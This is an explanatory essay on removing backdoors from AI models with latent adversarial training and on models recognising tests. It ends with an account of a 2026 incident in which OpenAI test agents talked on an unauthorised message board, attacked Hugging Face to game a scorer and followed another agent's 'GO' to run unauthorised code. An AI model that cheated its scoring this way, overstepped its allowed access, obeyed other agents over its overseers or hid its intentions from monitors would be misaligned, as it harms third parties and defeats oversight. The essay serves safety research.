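Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in three kinds of model by tampering with their training data. They then trained each model further on clean data, without the triggers, using ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random changes to the activations. For the text models, ordinary adversarial training altered the numbers that represent each token instead of the words themselves, because searching over words would have been slow.

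They plotted the best available trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness for the two classifiers, and measured the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means developers have to give up less of one to get more of the other.

| Model | Planted triggers | Latent training compared with ordinary adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifier | Four small patches | 68% greater improvement |
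| Image classifier | Four natural features of photographs | 1.5% greater improvement |
| Injury classifier, trained on Redwood's data | Eight particular texts | 1.0% greater improvement |
| Chatbot, first dataset | Eight keywords | Better |
| Chatbot, second dataset | The same eight keywords | Worse |

Only the result for patches is large. The chatbot results depended on the choice of clean data, even though the backdoors were the same. In some configurations, all three methods, including the random changes, made the chatbot's backdoors stronger. This fits the warning from "Sleeper Agents". A developer who can't test the trigger might therefore make a backdoor worse without knowing.

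The researchers also tested the image classifier on 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack from the collection that Kang and colleagues had started. Latent training again gave a 68% greater improvement. Most versions of the classifier given ordinary adversarial training became less robust to these attacks. On Redwood's injury task, latent training gave only a 1.1% greater improvement against human-written attacks.

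### Aiming at a known kind of harm

The attacks in these experiments tried to make the model's output wrong in any way at all. Sheshadri and colleagues instead chose a harmful output, ỹ, and looked for the change to the activations that made it most likely:

minimise loss(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

They then trained the model to give a good answer despite this change. In practice, they altered four layers at once, each with its own limit.

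They tried this on five chatbots in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Each chatbot gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret keyword. A separate model scored how safe the answers were, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the average scores for four of the backdoors:

| Backdoor | Before, with trigger | Ordinary safety training, with trigger | Latent training, with trigger | Latent training, no trigger |
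| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| B | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| C | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| D | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Ordinary safety training, which taught the chatbots to prefer harmless answers, did little to weaken backdoor C and strengthened the fifth backdoor. Adding latent attacks greatly weakened every backdoor, though the researchers never used the real triggers in training. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the method solves the problem posed by "Sleeper Agents".

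That claim goes further than the evidence. They didn't test the method on the sleeper agent itself, and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The scores also remained lower with the trigger than without it, especially for backdoor C. The keyword may lower the score a little just by making the prompt look odd, but some of the backdoor's effect may also have survived.

The method also needs examples of the harmful behaviour. The researchers didn't know the triggers, but they knew that the backdoors produced harmful text, and they had plenty of such text to use as targets for the attack. A developer worried about misalignment might not know what the bad behaviour would be. If it were subtly flawed safety research, for instance, examples would be hard to collect.

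The same technique helped against jailbreaks. A gradient-based text attack succeeded 19.7% of the time against one version of Llama 3, an open chatbot, and 3.9% of the time after researchers trained it to refuse harmful requests. When they also attacked the chatbot's token representations and activations during training, the success rate fell to 0.9%. The chatbot's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers still found some jailbreaks that worked when they experimented with prompts.

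Another experiment suggests that such training can hide abilities without removing them. Sheshadri and colleagues made a model "forget" potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retrained it repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material. This restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance with existing methods of forgetting, and still restored 59.9% when latent attacks were added to those methods. Removing knowledge isn't the same as removing a bad aim, but in both cases a developer who can't trigger the behaviour will struggle to tell whether it has gone or is only hard to reach.

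### Planted and unplanted misbehaviour

One objection to all these experiments is that a planted behaviour may be unlike one that arises during training. Researchers usually plant a simple link between a fixed trigger and a particular kind of output. The link may have little to do with the rest of what the model does, so training might be able to remove it without affecting anything else. A model with an unintended aim could have many ways of acting on it, and might act on it in situations it had never encountered, so removing one trigger wouldn't remove the aim.

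The difference could also make unplanted misbehaviour easier to remove. Researchers who plant a backdoor train the model to misbehave reliably under certain conditions and to behave normally otherwise. Misbehaviour that arises from ordinary training might never be so well hidden, in which case attackers would find signs of it outside the conditions that normally trigger it.

"Sleeper Agents" gives an actual case in which a developer could see improvement on every prompt they had tried while the behaviour they were worried about remained. That is a useful warning about testing, regardless of how the model acquired the behaviour. But the paper doesn't show that hidden misalignment is likely, and the removal of five keyword backdoors doesn't show that developers could remove such misalignment.

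### Tests that a model can recognise

A model could also misbehave only when it does not suspect that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that models sometimes recognise tests, and that this can affect how they behave. Any situation that developers create to elicit such misbehaviour is itself a test, so they have to make it convincing enough that the model does not suspect this.

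That is easier than factoring RSA-2048. Developers could base tests on real conversations, so that a model that can't tell tests from real use risks being caught whenever it misbehaves. But adversarial search may make matters worse if it finds strange inputs that no ordinary user would write, because a model could learn that such inputs usually come from testers. This is the same mistake as learning to recognise the contractors' style in Redwood's project. Latent attacks might help because they can start from an ordinary prompt.

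Detecting a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, and can lead a model that optimises for a high score to cheat.

### The Hugging Face incident

This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The models worked as agents, able to take actions on a computer as well as write text. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked in order to trick it.

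OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns of misalignment: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. An attacker's input was not among the causes that OpenAI identified. The behaviour didn't need a secret trigger either, since an ordinary task that happened to be impossible was often enough to make an agent look for a way to cheat. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

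The closest thing to an adversarial input was a message from another agent. One agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This resembles a prompt injection, and a model trained to ignore instructions from unauthorised sources might have stopped. Such training could have kept the attack smaller, but it wouldn't have removed the first agents' reason for cheating, since they started before there were other agents to follow.

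More robust scoring might have helped while the main model responsible was still in training. OpenAI found that some cheating had earned rewards and that cheating became more common over the training runs. FAR.AI had described this problem of exploitable judges, although much of the cheating exploited flaws in the software around the model rather than errors in a neural network. During the July test, a stricter scorer might have made no difference. The agents soon had answers that would have passed, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got those answers.

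Worst-case testing could have exposed the behaviour if testers had given the model impossible tasks and plenty of time. But finding it was only part of the problem, because one OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. The agents also had not hidden what they were doing in their written reasoning. OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that its current system for monitoring that reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The same monitoring might not catch a model that kept its intentions out of its reasoning.
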